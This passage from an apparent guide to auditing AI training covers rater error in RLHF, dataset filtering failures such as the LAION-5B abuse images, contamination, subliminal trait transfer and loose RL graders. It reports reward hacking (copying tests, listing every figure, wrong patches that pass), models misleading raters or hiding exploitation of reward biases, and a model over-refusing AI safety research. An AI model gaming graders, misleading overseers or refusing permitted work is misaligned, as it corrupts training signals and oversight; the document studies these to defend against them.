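Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passages. The language model saw only the first part of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward only by sounding correct.

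Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used the general reward model, with a newer language model and the full passages given to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passages from the reward model and truncated them for the language model, as in the original, accuracy was barely better than guessing. Even then, they did not see reward rise while accuracy fell, so the original result seems fragile. But they reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluation.

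*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage imitates the situation of real raters, who don't have time to check long documents.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The results are better evidence of what can happen when a reward can't depend on the facts. Raters who skip the source document create a similar problem, even if the software works correctly. An auditor should therefore take a few dozen random pairs and check exactly what the raters saw and what text reached the reward model.

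### Re-judging a sample of choices

Experts begin the audit by re-judging a stratified sample of pairs, with the original choices hidden and the answers in random order. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists long answers, fluent but wrong answers, and changes in raters' standards over time as common sources of error, so it makes sense to group pairs by length difference, confidence of tone, date and rater.

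The auditor then calculates the raters' error rate separately for pairs where the experts preferred the shorter answer and pairs where they preferred the longer one. In the example of 20% random flips, the rate would be 20% in both groups, while with the length shortcut it would be 30% in the first group and zero in the second. If each group contains 200 pairs, the margin of error is about six points, which is small enough to see the difference.

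Experts need good instructions and enough time to check facts. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for text and images, told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and the share of unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working without LLMs matched human-verified choices less often than people working with them, especially on questions with objective answers.

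Experts can also disagree for good reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreements between experts on the safety of mental-health chatbots to different clinical philosophies. An auditor should count a choice as wrong only if the experts largely agree, and record the rest as disputed. A label that contradicts the rater's own preference is easier to classify. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats such a label as an error, but accepts that two people may grade the losing answer differently.

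It also helps to show some pairs to the same rater twice, with the order reversed the second time. This catches raters who always pick the first answer, because they contradict themselves, but it misses those who consistently pick the longer one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss raters who interpret a word like "helpful" in different ways.

Judging the same pairs again can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer that the pairs don't include. If both answers in every pair are secular, even perfect raters can't show that some people would have preferred a religious one. Zhang and colleagues found that when they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across 21 models. When they asked for four answers with diverse values, this rose to 60%.

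### Finding out what raters reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find shortcuts that an auditor may not know to look for. For each pair of answers, the method converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A program called a sparse autoencoder then breaks these differences into 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. An LLM describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

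They applied this to seven datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, so a company that mixes the two datasets trains its reward model on contradictory preferences about refusals. Relabelling the harmful examples in LMArena raised a reward model's score on a safety test by 37% without reducing its general performance.

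The method finds correlations, so a feature that predicts raters' choices may not have caused them. It also misses part of what raters respond to. Predictions based on its features improved on guessing by only 67% as much as an ordinary reward model's did. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because their method is unlikely to detect correctness, so it won't find raters who approve answers that are fluent but wrong.

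### Pairs that differ in one respect

To test whether a feature affects the reward model's scores, the auditor can build pairs of answers that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. An LLM rewrites a real answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it again. Using two rewritten versions means that any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. People also judge the pairs, and the auditor calculates two figures:

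skew = pairs where the model prefers the exaggerated version / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the model disagrees with most people / all pairs

An auditor needs to measure both how often a model prefers answers with a given feature and how often it disagrees with people about the same pairs of answers. Models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked the lists too, so reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of pairs. Reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, but not in the same pairs, and they disagreed with the majority in about 40% of them. LLMs used as judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was excessively flattering.

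Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models trained on this collection disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, which suggests that training can turn a slight tendency in the data into a strong one.

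Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for flattery and lists. An auditor should therefore retest every feature after a correction.

Paired tests can miss combinations of features, as well as individual features that nobody thought to test. For example, one real reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins, which few auditors would have thought to check. The published pairs were all single exchanges in English, but flattery may matter more in a long conversation. The human verdicts were majority votes of three online raters, who may have taken shortcuts themselves.

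### Testing the reward model on known answers

The auditor can also give the reward model pairs where one answer is known to be better, and count how often the model scores that answer higher. These pairs work like gold items, so they should include hard cases, such as wrong answers that are fluent, detailed and confident.

A reward model can have a good average score and still have a serious fault. If the correct answer is the longer one in 80% of the test pairs, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer will score 80%. It will be wrong on every pair where the correct answer is shorter, so the auditor should report results on those pairs separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their corrections for bias left the average score on RewardBench, a popular test of this kind, almost unchanged. A team that relied on RewardBench alone would have seen little difference between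 the more and less biased reward models.

These tests also can't show how the main model will respond to the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during RL training and trained copies of them on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. Later versions were more likely to do what they had learned the grader rewards, even when users or developers wanted the opposite. A fault in the reward may therefore have more influence late in training, although the study covered only a single run without safety training.

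### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

RL favours the answers with the highest scores, which may look quite different from the answers in a test set. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick that the reward model greatly overvalues. In a random sample of pairs, only about 2% would include the trick, so it would hardly affect the reward model's accuracy. But if the auditor generates 100 answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of the 100 contains the trick is

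1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

and the trick will appear in up to 63% of the answers she keeps. She should read the winners for a few hundred requests alongside randomly chosen answers to the same requests, without knowing which is which. If she often prefers the random answer, the reward model is probably overvaluing something.

Simple counts across many outputs also help. Chandna and colleagues began examining the code after noticing that their trained models nearly always answered with the same letter. The original team's starting model chose "B" for 88.5% of questions, which nobody would notice by reading a few convincing arguments.

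People reading the winning responses can be fooled just as raters can, so they need the source documents, full test results and enough time to use them. They also see only what the current model writes. Training may produce new tricks, so the auditor has to repeat the exercise with later versions. Even then, a model could behave well while people are checking. Researchers have trained a model to exploit a reward model's biases while hiding that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version for testing audit methods.

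## Auditing how training data was selected and filtered

During curation, engineers choose sources, remove duplicates, filter out poor or harmful items, and decide how much of each dataset to mix in. Many teams also add *synthetic data*, which another model has produced. One filter setting can affect millions of items, so a careless decision here can do far more damage than a wrong label. Each step has its own tempting shortcut:

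| Step | Common shortcut | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Trusting the licence shown on a download site | Mistakes by whoever uploaded the dataset |
| Removing duplicates | Comparing only web addresses or exact text | The same item at another address |
| Quality filtering | Reading only what the filter kept | Good items it threw away |
| Safety filtering | Accepting a low overall rate of harmful items | Rare items that do serious harm |
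| Mixing | Checking each dataset separately | Patterns in the combined data |
| Adding synthetic data | Searching for unwanted content | Traits that pass through unrelated content |

### Checking what the filter threw away

An auditor should start by sampling both the items that a filter kept and those it discarded. Suppose the company with the sustainability reports runs 100,000 pages through a quality filter, which keeps 80,000. The auditor takes 500 pages from each group and asks someone to judge them without knowing which group they came from. If 2% of the kept pages are unusable and 30% of the discarded ones are perfectly good, the filter has kept about 1,600 bad pages and thrown away 6,000 good ones:

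false accept rate = bad items kept / all bad items = 1,600 / 15,600 = 10%

false reject rate = good items discarded / all good items = 6,000 / 84,400 = 7%

A team that read only the kept pages would see that 98% of them were good and probably stop there.

The auditor should also calculate these rates for each source. Suppose small firms supplied 10,000 of the pages, often as poor scans, and the filter discarded 6,000 of them, including 4,500 good ones. If 98% of the 4,000 it kept are good, the filter discarded 53% of the good pages from small firms and only 2% of those from other sources. The trained model will probably be worse at reading small firms' reports, even though the overall false reject rate looked tolerable.

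LAION-5B, a public collection of links to 5.85 billion captioned images, is an example of a dataset with errors concentrated in one group. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp found that language-detection software had classified 34 million of its captions as Luxembourgish, which about 300,000 people speak. Most of the captions they looked at were in English or some other language. The 34 million captions are only 0.6% of the dataset, so errors in them would hardly change the software's average accuracy.

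Duplicates need a similar check, because repeated items get extra weight in training. Schuhmann (2021) explains in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* that the makers of this predecessor to LAION-5B looked for duplicates by comparing web addresses and captions but not images, so copies at different addresses stayed in. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that LAION-5B contains 700 million duplicate images.

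### The illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released the LAION-5B dataset for research in 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION had tried to filter out such images, which shows that a safety filter can look strict and still fail.

LAION's filters relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. According to Schuhmann's description of the earlier dataset, a program compared each image with a list of categories and tagged it as sexual, possibly sexual or unlikely to be sexual. It dropped images with either of the first two tags if their captions contained words related to children. It also used CLIP to look for children in the images. The caption check covered only images with those two tags, so it could not catch sexual images that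 the program had wrongly tagged as unlikely to be sexual.

The team tested the tags on 3,456 images from the finished dataset. The program had correctly tagged four sexual images, missed eight, and wrongly tagged 73 harmless ones, so its recall was one third. Schuhmann judged that this was not an issue because less than 1% of the dataset was sexual, but eight misses in 3,456 images, scaled up to 413 million, would be nearly a million images. The team also inspected images that the filters had dropped, found many harmless ones, and concluded that the filtering was very conservative. This check could not show that the dataset was safe, because a filter can discard many harmless images and still let harmful ones through.

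The LAION-5B team built a new classifier for sexual content. They tried to remove illegal images but kept other unsafe ones, each with a score, so that users could decide what to exclude. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, warned that "harmful images are likely to pass".

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the Stanford search. Thiel used PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and also looked for images similar to the matches. *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (404 Media, 2023) reports that he started with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. Most American researchers cannot legally view such material, so the Canadian Centre for Child Protection verified the matches. The search found 3,226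 suspected images, and outside organisations verified 1,008 of them. Thiel called the count a significant underestimate, partly because fingerprint lists are incomplete and many links no longer worked.

The verified images were about 0.000017% of the dataset. By the formula given earlier, a random sample would need about 17 million images to have a 95% chance of including one. Thiel found them by using the classifier's scores to narrow the search. LAION had those scores before release, and Thiel told 404 Media that it could have used a similar method but did not appear to have consulted child safety experts at first. LAION also missed a later warning in August 2022, when a user reported a suspicious entry that nobody dealt with for seven months.

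LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection organisations, plus Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 links. It calls this figure an upper bound, but a fingerprint search can find only images that somebody has already identified. LAION conceded that filters alone are not reliable enough and advised other dataset builders to use such fingerprint lists. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already been trained on parts of the original dataset before LAION withdrew it.

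Later datasets have stricter safety checks, though these have gaps too. *DataComp* (2023) chose the threshold for its image filter using a random sample of 40,000 images labeled by Google's detection software, so the filter may miss the same kinds of unsafe images as that software. *MONET* (2026) removed an image if any one of several detectors flagged it, which lets fewer unsafe images through but removes more safe ones. It then inspected the 100 images most similar to a small set of known unsafe ones and found nothing harmful, but this is weak evidence about unsafe images of other kinds. Captions need their own filter, because *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found that filtering by image alone left hateful text in the dataset.

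### Changing the filter and training small models

Next, the auditor should re-run the filter with slightly different settings. LAION-5B includes English captions only if CLIP scored their similarity to the image at 0.28 or higher. The threshold for other captions was 0.26. Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising these thresholds by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million items, or 16% of the dataset.

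A large change in size doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, so the auditor needs to look at a sample of the items that would move in or out. If those just above the threshold are no better than those just below it, the score isn't separating good from bad at that point, and the team needs another reason for setting the threshold there. The auditor can also change items in ways that shouldn't matter, such as saving an image in another format, and count how often the filter's decision changes.

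To find out whether filtering helps, a team can train one small model on filtered data and another on the same number of randomly chosen unfiltered items. If one dataset is larger, its size may explain any difference in performance. The team should repeat the comparison with different random starting points and report the results by source, since a filter could improve the model's average score while making it worse on small firms' reports.

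The builders of LAION-5B trained models on their data to test whether the dataset as a whole was useful. A model trained on the 400-million-image version scored 62.9% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's original model. This was good evidence that public data could replace OpenAI's private collection, but the test didn't isolate the effect of the filter and could not reveal a few thousand illegal images. Buschek and Thorp also describe a circularity in how LAION set the filter's threshold. LAION trained a model on a sample of the data and checked its scores on tests such as ImageNet. Tuning a filter this way will favour data that resembles the test.

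### Tracing sources and licences

The auditor then works out where each dataset came from and what its licence allows. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. For each dataset, the researchers gathered licence information from download sites, code repositories and papers, then looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself. If a dataset had several licences, the researchers applied the strictest conditions.

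GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers look up datasets, listed no licence for 69–72% of them. The manual search reduced that share to about 31%. The sites also listed licences as more permissive than they were in 16–29% of cases. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data.

These figures combine missing licences with wrong ones. The licence information on Hugging Face differed from the audit's for 65% of datasets, but in about three quarters of those cases Hugging Face listed no licence where the audit had found one. The wrong licences are still a serious problem. Of 432 datasets that their creators had restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as available for commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. It listed the correct kind of restriction for only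 about a fifth of them.

The audit depends on what dataset authors reported about their own work, and authors can't license material they don't own. It also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that this classification is disputed for people who didn't generate the output themselves.

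Developers often repackage datasets several times, so an auditor should trace each one back to its original source and record any model that generated part of the data. Later experiments show that knowing which model was used matters for more than licensing.

### Searching for test material

If test questions end up in the training data, a model can score well by memorizing the answers. Some test makers therefore include a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can search for. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says the company uses canary strings to keep public alignment tests out of its training data. Searching for the string misses any copies of the questions that don't include it.

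An overlap search can catch some of the test questions copied into the training data. The auditor breaks each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looks for those runs in the data. For images, she can compare fingerprints. To measure the search's recall, she can add some lightly altered test questions to a spare copy of the data and count how many the search finds. Paraphrases and translations are the hardest to catch.

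She should then report the model's score with and without the overlapping questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 overlapping questions correctly and 70% of the other 800. Its overall score is 74%, but 70% is a better estimate of how it will do on new questions. The overlapping questions may be easier, so she can check whether a model that never trained on them shows the same gap.

LAION-5B left this check for later and considered overlap unlikely to be a serious problem, because OpenAI had found that it had little effect in CLIP's training data. That was a reasonable guess, but OpenAI had examined a different dataset. In RVL-CDIP, 35% of the test documents had near-duplicates in the training set.

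### When every item looks fine

Some faults exist only in the training data as a whole. Suppose one dataset contains 10,000 harmful requests written as long, formal instructions, each followed by a refusal, and another contains 2,000 harmless requests in the same style, each with a helpful answer. Every response is correct, but 83% of the formal requests are refused. A model trained on both datasets can learn to refuse requests because of their style, and a reviewer who reads one item at a time won't notice the imbalance.

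Anthropic describes a case in which a model refused too many requests about AI safety research. It traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach the model to behave safely when carrying out tasks on its own as an agent. The imbalance made the model refuse too many prompts with certain stylistic features.

Anthropic showed that the stylistic features themselves affected how often the model refused. An auditor can test for this by writing the same request with and without a feature and comparing the refusal rates. Anthropic then corrected the imbalance without training the model on any AI safety research requests. Adding examples of helpful answers to such requests might have stopped the model from refusing them while leaving it just as likely to refuse other harmless prompts in the same style.

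Anthropic also says that, as a general rule for such corrections, it keeps the new training data, the test it uses to develop the fix, and its broader monitoring separate from one another. The published account doesn't identify the stylistic features or give refusal rates before and after the correction, so outsiders can't judge how much of the problem the imbalance explained.

An auditor can look for imbalances before training by counting how often each kind of answer appears with each style, topic and source. She should count these in the final mixture, because combining a balanced dataset with others can introduce imbalances.

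### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data can also pass on the habits of the model that generated it. Some are easy to search for, such as an overused word, but others can't be detected by a content filter. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preferences from data with no apparent connection to them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

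*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a model, the *teacher*, to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove any output that refers to cats, then train a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the rest. When asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", the student often shows the teacher's preference, even though its training data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model.

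Ordinary text can also pass a preference from a teacher model to a student model. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026), student models were trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

Cloud and colleagues argued that the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When both start with the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher's output can also move its parameters towards the teacher's in other respects. They found no transfer between models that started from different parameters.

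Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a teacher model's preference for an animal transfers to a student much more strongly when the two share a base model, but that a shared base isn't necessary. They compared students trained on the teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unmodified model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two differed in their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and another model family, OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

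How often each number appeared also carried part of the signal. Pythia students trained on random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the teacher's still acquired 40–92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. An auditor might therefore detect something odd by comparing these frequencies with those in an unmodified model's output. She still wouldn't know which preference they carried, and earlier studies of chat models found that similar replacements removed most of the effect.

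A content filter is therefore not enough for synthetic data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Using a generator from a different model family is also sensible where possible. For important datasets, the team can train one copy of its own base model on the synthetic data and another on similar data from an unmodified generator, then compare their behaviour. The comparison should cover many traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits related to the generator's can shift as well. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), most existing defences work only if the team already knows which trait to look for.

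How much this matters in commercial training is still unclear. Most of the experiments involve harmless preferences and fairly small models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, although Tang and colleagues also saw it when they trained all of a model's parameters. If a trait gets through, it may last. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. A record of which model wrote the data should therefore also list the models that wrote that model's training data.

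## Testing graders before reinforcement learning

Teams usually test a grader by checking that it accepts the reference solution. This test catches crashes and contradictions, but it can't show whether the grader accepts wrong work or rejects correct work that differs from the reference.

### How an attempt becomes a reward

In a typical coding task, the model gets a description of a bug and a copy of the software. It edits the code, and the grader runs two sets of tests that the model normally can't see. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second already passes and should still pass after the edit, to confirm that nothing else broke. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. When the task is to solve a maths problem or find a figure in a report, the grader compares the model's answer with a reference answer.

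Many developers then use GRPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same task. The model makes, say, eight attempts, and training makes responses like those that scored above the group's average more likely and responses like those below it less likely. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

Let a be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong attempts that earn the reward, and b the false-reject rate, the share of right attempts that don't. Right work earns 1 − b on average and wrong work earns a, so the gap between them is

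1 − a − b

If a is 5% and b is 10%, the gap (1 − a − b) is 0.85. Training favours right work when the gap is positive and wrong work when it is negative. At zero, the reward contains no information about whether the work is right.

Random errors only narrow the gap. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which random mistakes in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training. Those mistakes changed from one attempt to the next, so they averaged out. But real graders repeat their mistakes, because a test that misses a bug will miss it every time.

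Some repeated mistakes cancel out. *X-Coder* (2026), a paper on training models for programming contests, reports a 5.27% error rate for its individual tests. Its reward is the fraction of tests passed. If all eight attempts at a problem fail a faulty test, their scores fall by the same amount, and comparing each score with the group's average removes the effect. A faulty test that fails some solutions and passes others still distorts the comparison.

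### When one wrong method always passes

The average gap can be large even when a grader has a serious fault. Suppose the emissions grader gives full marks to any answer that contains the reference figure, now corrected to 533. A model can then always pass by listing every figure in the table. Before training, 50 of 100 attempts give the right figure, 49 give a wrong one, and one lists the whole table. The grader wrongly accepts only the attempt that lists the table, so its false-accept rate is 1 in 50, or 2%. It also rejects 10% of the right answers because they use a different unit, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88.

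Suppose for simplicity that each round of training multiplies each method's share of attempts by its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Single wrong figures get no reward and disappear. Listing the table gets a reward of 1 and giving the right figure gets an average of 0.9, so the ratio of lists to right answers grows by a factor of 1 / 0.9 each round. Lists make up 14% of attempts after 20 rounds and 92% after 60. By then every wrong attempt is a list, so a is 100% and the gap is 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1, although the grader hasn't changed.

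If the grader accepted the right figure in any unit, both methods would earn a reward of 1, and training would leave the ratio at one list for every 50 right answers. But if a table was too hard for the model to read, listing might be the only method that earned a reward, and training would strengthen it from the start.

Such takeovers have happened in experiments. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a small coding model trained on prompts that included the tests and learned to copy them into its answers. It passed 92.0% of 500 test problems but scored 1.8% on the measure the paper uses to expose this copying. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes a training run with a weak grader that responses could influence. After 80 steps, 24.2% of the model's attempts passed the weak grader but failed the real tests.

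An auditor therefore needs to know not only the average false-accept rate but also whether any single wrong method passes nearly every time and, if one does, on how many tasks it works.

### Submitting work whose quality is known

The basic procedure is to give the same program that will calculate rewards during training both work that should pass and work that should fail.

| What to submit | Correct reward | Fault it can reveal |
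|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Full | Broken set-up, or tests that contradict the reference |
| The unchanged code or an empty answer | None | Tests that check nothing relevant |
| A correct solution that differs from the reference | Full | Tests that are too strict |
| A plausible wrong solution | None | Tests that are too loose |
| The reference output with some values changed | None | Ignored fields or overly wide tolerances |

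*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) applied the first four checks to 21,099 coding tasks from three public datasets. About 15% failed the first two checks or would not run reliably. These included 1,652 tasks whose reference solution did not pass the task's own tests.

For the remaining 17,861 tasks, an LLM agent wrote wrong solutions that a competent programmer might produce from the bug description alone, and correct solutions that worked differently from the reference. It judged the tests too loose in 30.0% of tasks and too strict in 17.6%. In one task, the only relevant test ran an image function but ignored the result, so a solution that returned the image unchanged earned full marks. That task had passed the first two checks because the original code crashed and the reference solution didn't.

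The agent's verdicts depend on its own records of what it ran, which nobody checked independently. It could also call a correct solution wrong. But it had to find a solution that earned full marks before it could call a grader too loose, so that verdict is more reliable than one based only on reading the tests.

Zhang used a check that takes less work because it needs no invented solutions. The untrained model attempts each task 16 times, and the auditor runs its answers through both the planned tests and a much larger set. The share of passing answers that fail the larger set shows how loose the planned tests are. Ranking tasks by this share matched where the grader rewarded wrong answers during training, with a correlation of 0.80. The check can miss any method that the untrained model hasn't yet tried.

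### An audit that runs every claim

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for loose tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The audit has five steps:

1. An LLM reads the bug description, some of the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It writes up to three *patches*, or sets of code changes, that should pass the tests without fixing the bug.
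2. The benchmark's own grader runs the patches.
3. The auditor compares each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. An LLM chooses the inputs.
4. If a patch passed but behaves differently, an LLM writes new tests to block it.
5. The auditor runs each new test on the reference fix, which should pass, and on the wrong patch, which should fail.

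The third step compares passing patches with the reference fix, so that correct patches aren't counted as evidence of a faulty task. The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 127 patches, of which 25 passed, on 14 of 49 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. Rajan therefore counted 11 faulty tasks (22.4%) instead of 14 (28.6%).

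A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found passing patches that behaved differently from the reference on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. The false-accept problem looks more than twice as big with this attacker on the same tests. A team should attack its graders with a model at least as capable as the one it plans to train, and report which model it used.

Seeing part of the reference fix also helped the attacker. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks, and 31% of its passing patches were the reference fix. It may have memorized those fixes from its training data, or fixing the bug may have been the shortest way to pass the tests.

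These rates aren't reliable estimates for the whole benchmark. Rajan used the first 50 tasks in the dataset, dropping one whose reference fix failed, and all of them came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if the 49 tasks had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 22.4% would run from roughly 12% to 37%.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference also isn't always wrong, since the difference may be in behavior the bug description doesn't require. Counting only differences on inputs that the description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for the first attacker and 21.8% for the second. A person read the first attacker's passing patches, but nobody read the 179 from Sonnet 5.5 that behaved differently from the reference.

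### Checking the repairs and the judges

LLMs were much worse at repairing the tests than at writing wrong patches that passed them. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the wrong patches. The reference fix failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on it. Adding those 65 tests to the grader would have made it reject the one solution that everyone accepted as correct. Some of them called functions incorrectly, and one required the opposite of what the software's documentation described.

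Passing on the reference fix isn't enough either, because a test that checks nothing also passes. Rajan asked an LLM judge whether each new test would block the wrong patch, then ran the tests to check its answers. Running the tests could verify 61 of the judge's yes answers, and 30 of those were wrong. Even after an automatic check had removed the tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge was wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38%). In the run without that check, the judge rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

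The auditor's own software can fail too. A later run overwrote Rajan's file of wrong patches. As a result, in three of the four repair runs, nearly all the patches that the new tests were meant to block were different from the ones that had passed the grader. One script also applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, then ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message. An earlier version of the paper, which relied on the judge, had reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired.

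LLM judges seem better at recognising obvious cheating than subtly wrong code. In EvilGenie, a test of reward hacking cited by Zhang, LLM judges detected unambiguous cases well. In another study, cited by Rajan, a judge identified malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy. If code can check something, the auditor should run it instead of using an LLM judge. If the grader is an LLM, she can still test it on good and bad work from the table above and count its errors.

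Running every test also makes LLM repairs useful, because it catches the many bad ones. Rajan later used this approach on 324 wrong fixes in a public training dataset. For 290 of them, it produced tests that passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong one.

### Wrong fixes in real training data

An attacker can show which tricks a grader would accept, but a model in training may never try them. Rajan therefore examined work that had already passed tests. Developers had trained the model SWE-agent-LM-32B on SWE-smith's 5,016 records of coding attempts, which were selected because their patches had passed.

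Rajan ran 873 patches, one per task, whose text differed from the reference fix. About 61% behaved differently on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the bug description mentioned. An LLM reviewed this last group and labeled 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes. It labeled most of the others harmless, for example because they returned the same results in a different order.

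A second LLM, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both LLMs must call a case wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled any of the cases. The three models that reviewed them, including one that checked a sample of 40, were all from the Claude family, so they may make the same mistakes. The tasks came from only 12 of the dataset's 123 projects, and Rajan did not choose those 12 at random.

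Similar checks found wrong-fix rates of 5.4% in R2E-Gym, another training dataset, and 2.3% in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are much lower than the attackers' success rates. On the DeepSWE benchmark, an attacker beat the tests on 9 of 112 tasks, while 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were confirmed wrong. Both counts are minimums, but they suggest models submitted far fewer wrong patches than the tests would have allowed.

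Graders that score data instead of code need a different attack. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as by shuffling rows or adding noise. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, and one of them ignored most of the columns in a table. An LLM agent had failed to beat four of those five, with up to an hour for each attempt. The auditor can also easily test the emissions grader this way, by replacing 533 with last year's figure, a neighbouring firm's figure or the whole table.

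### Correct work that fails

Graders that are too strict waste training effort and can reward memorization instead of skill. If a test requires a detail that is missing from the task description, a model that has seen the reference solution may pass while an equally capable model fails.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description didn't give. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description. Three experts had carefully reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release but missed these faults.

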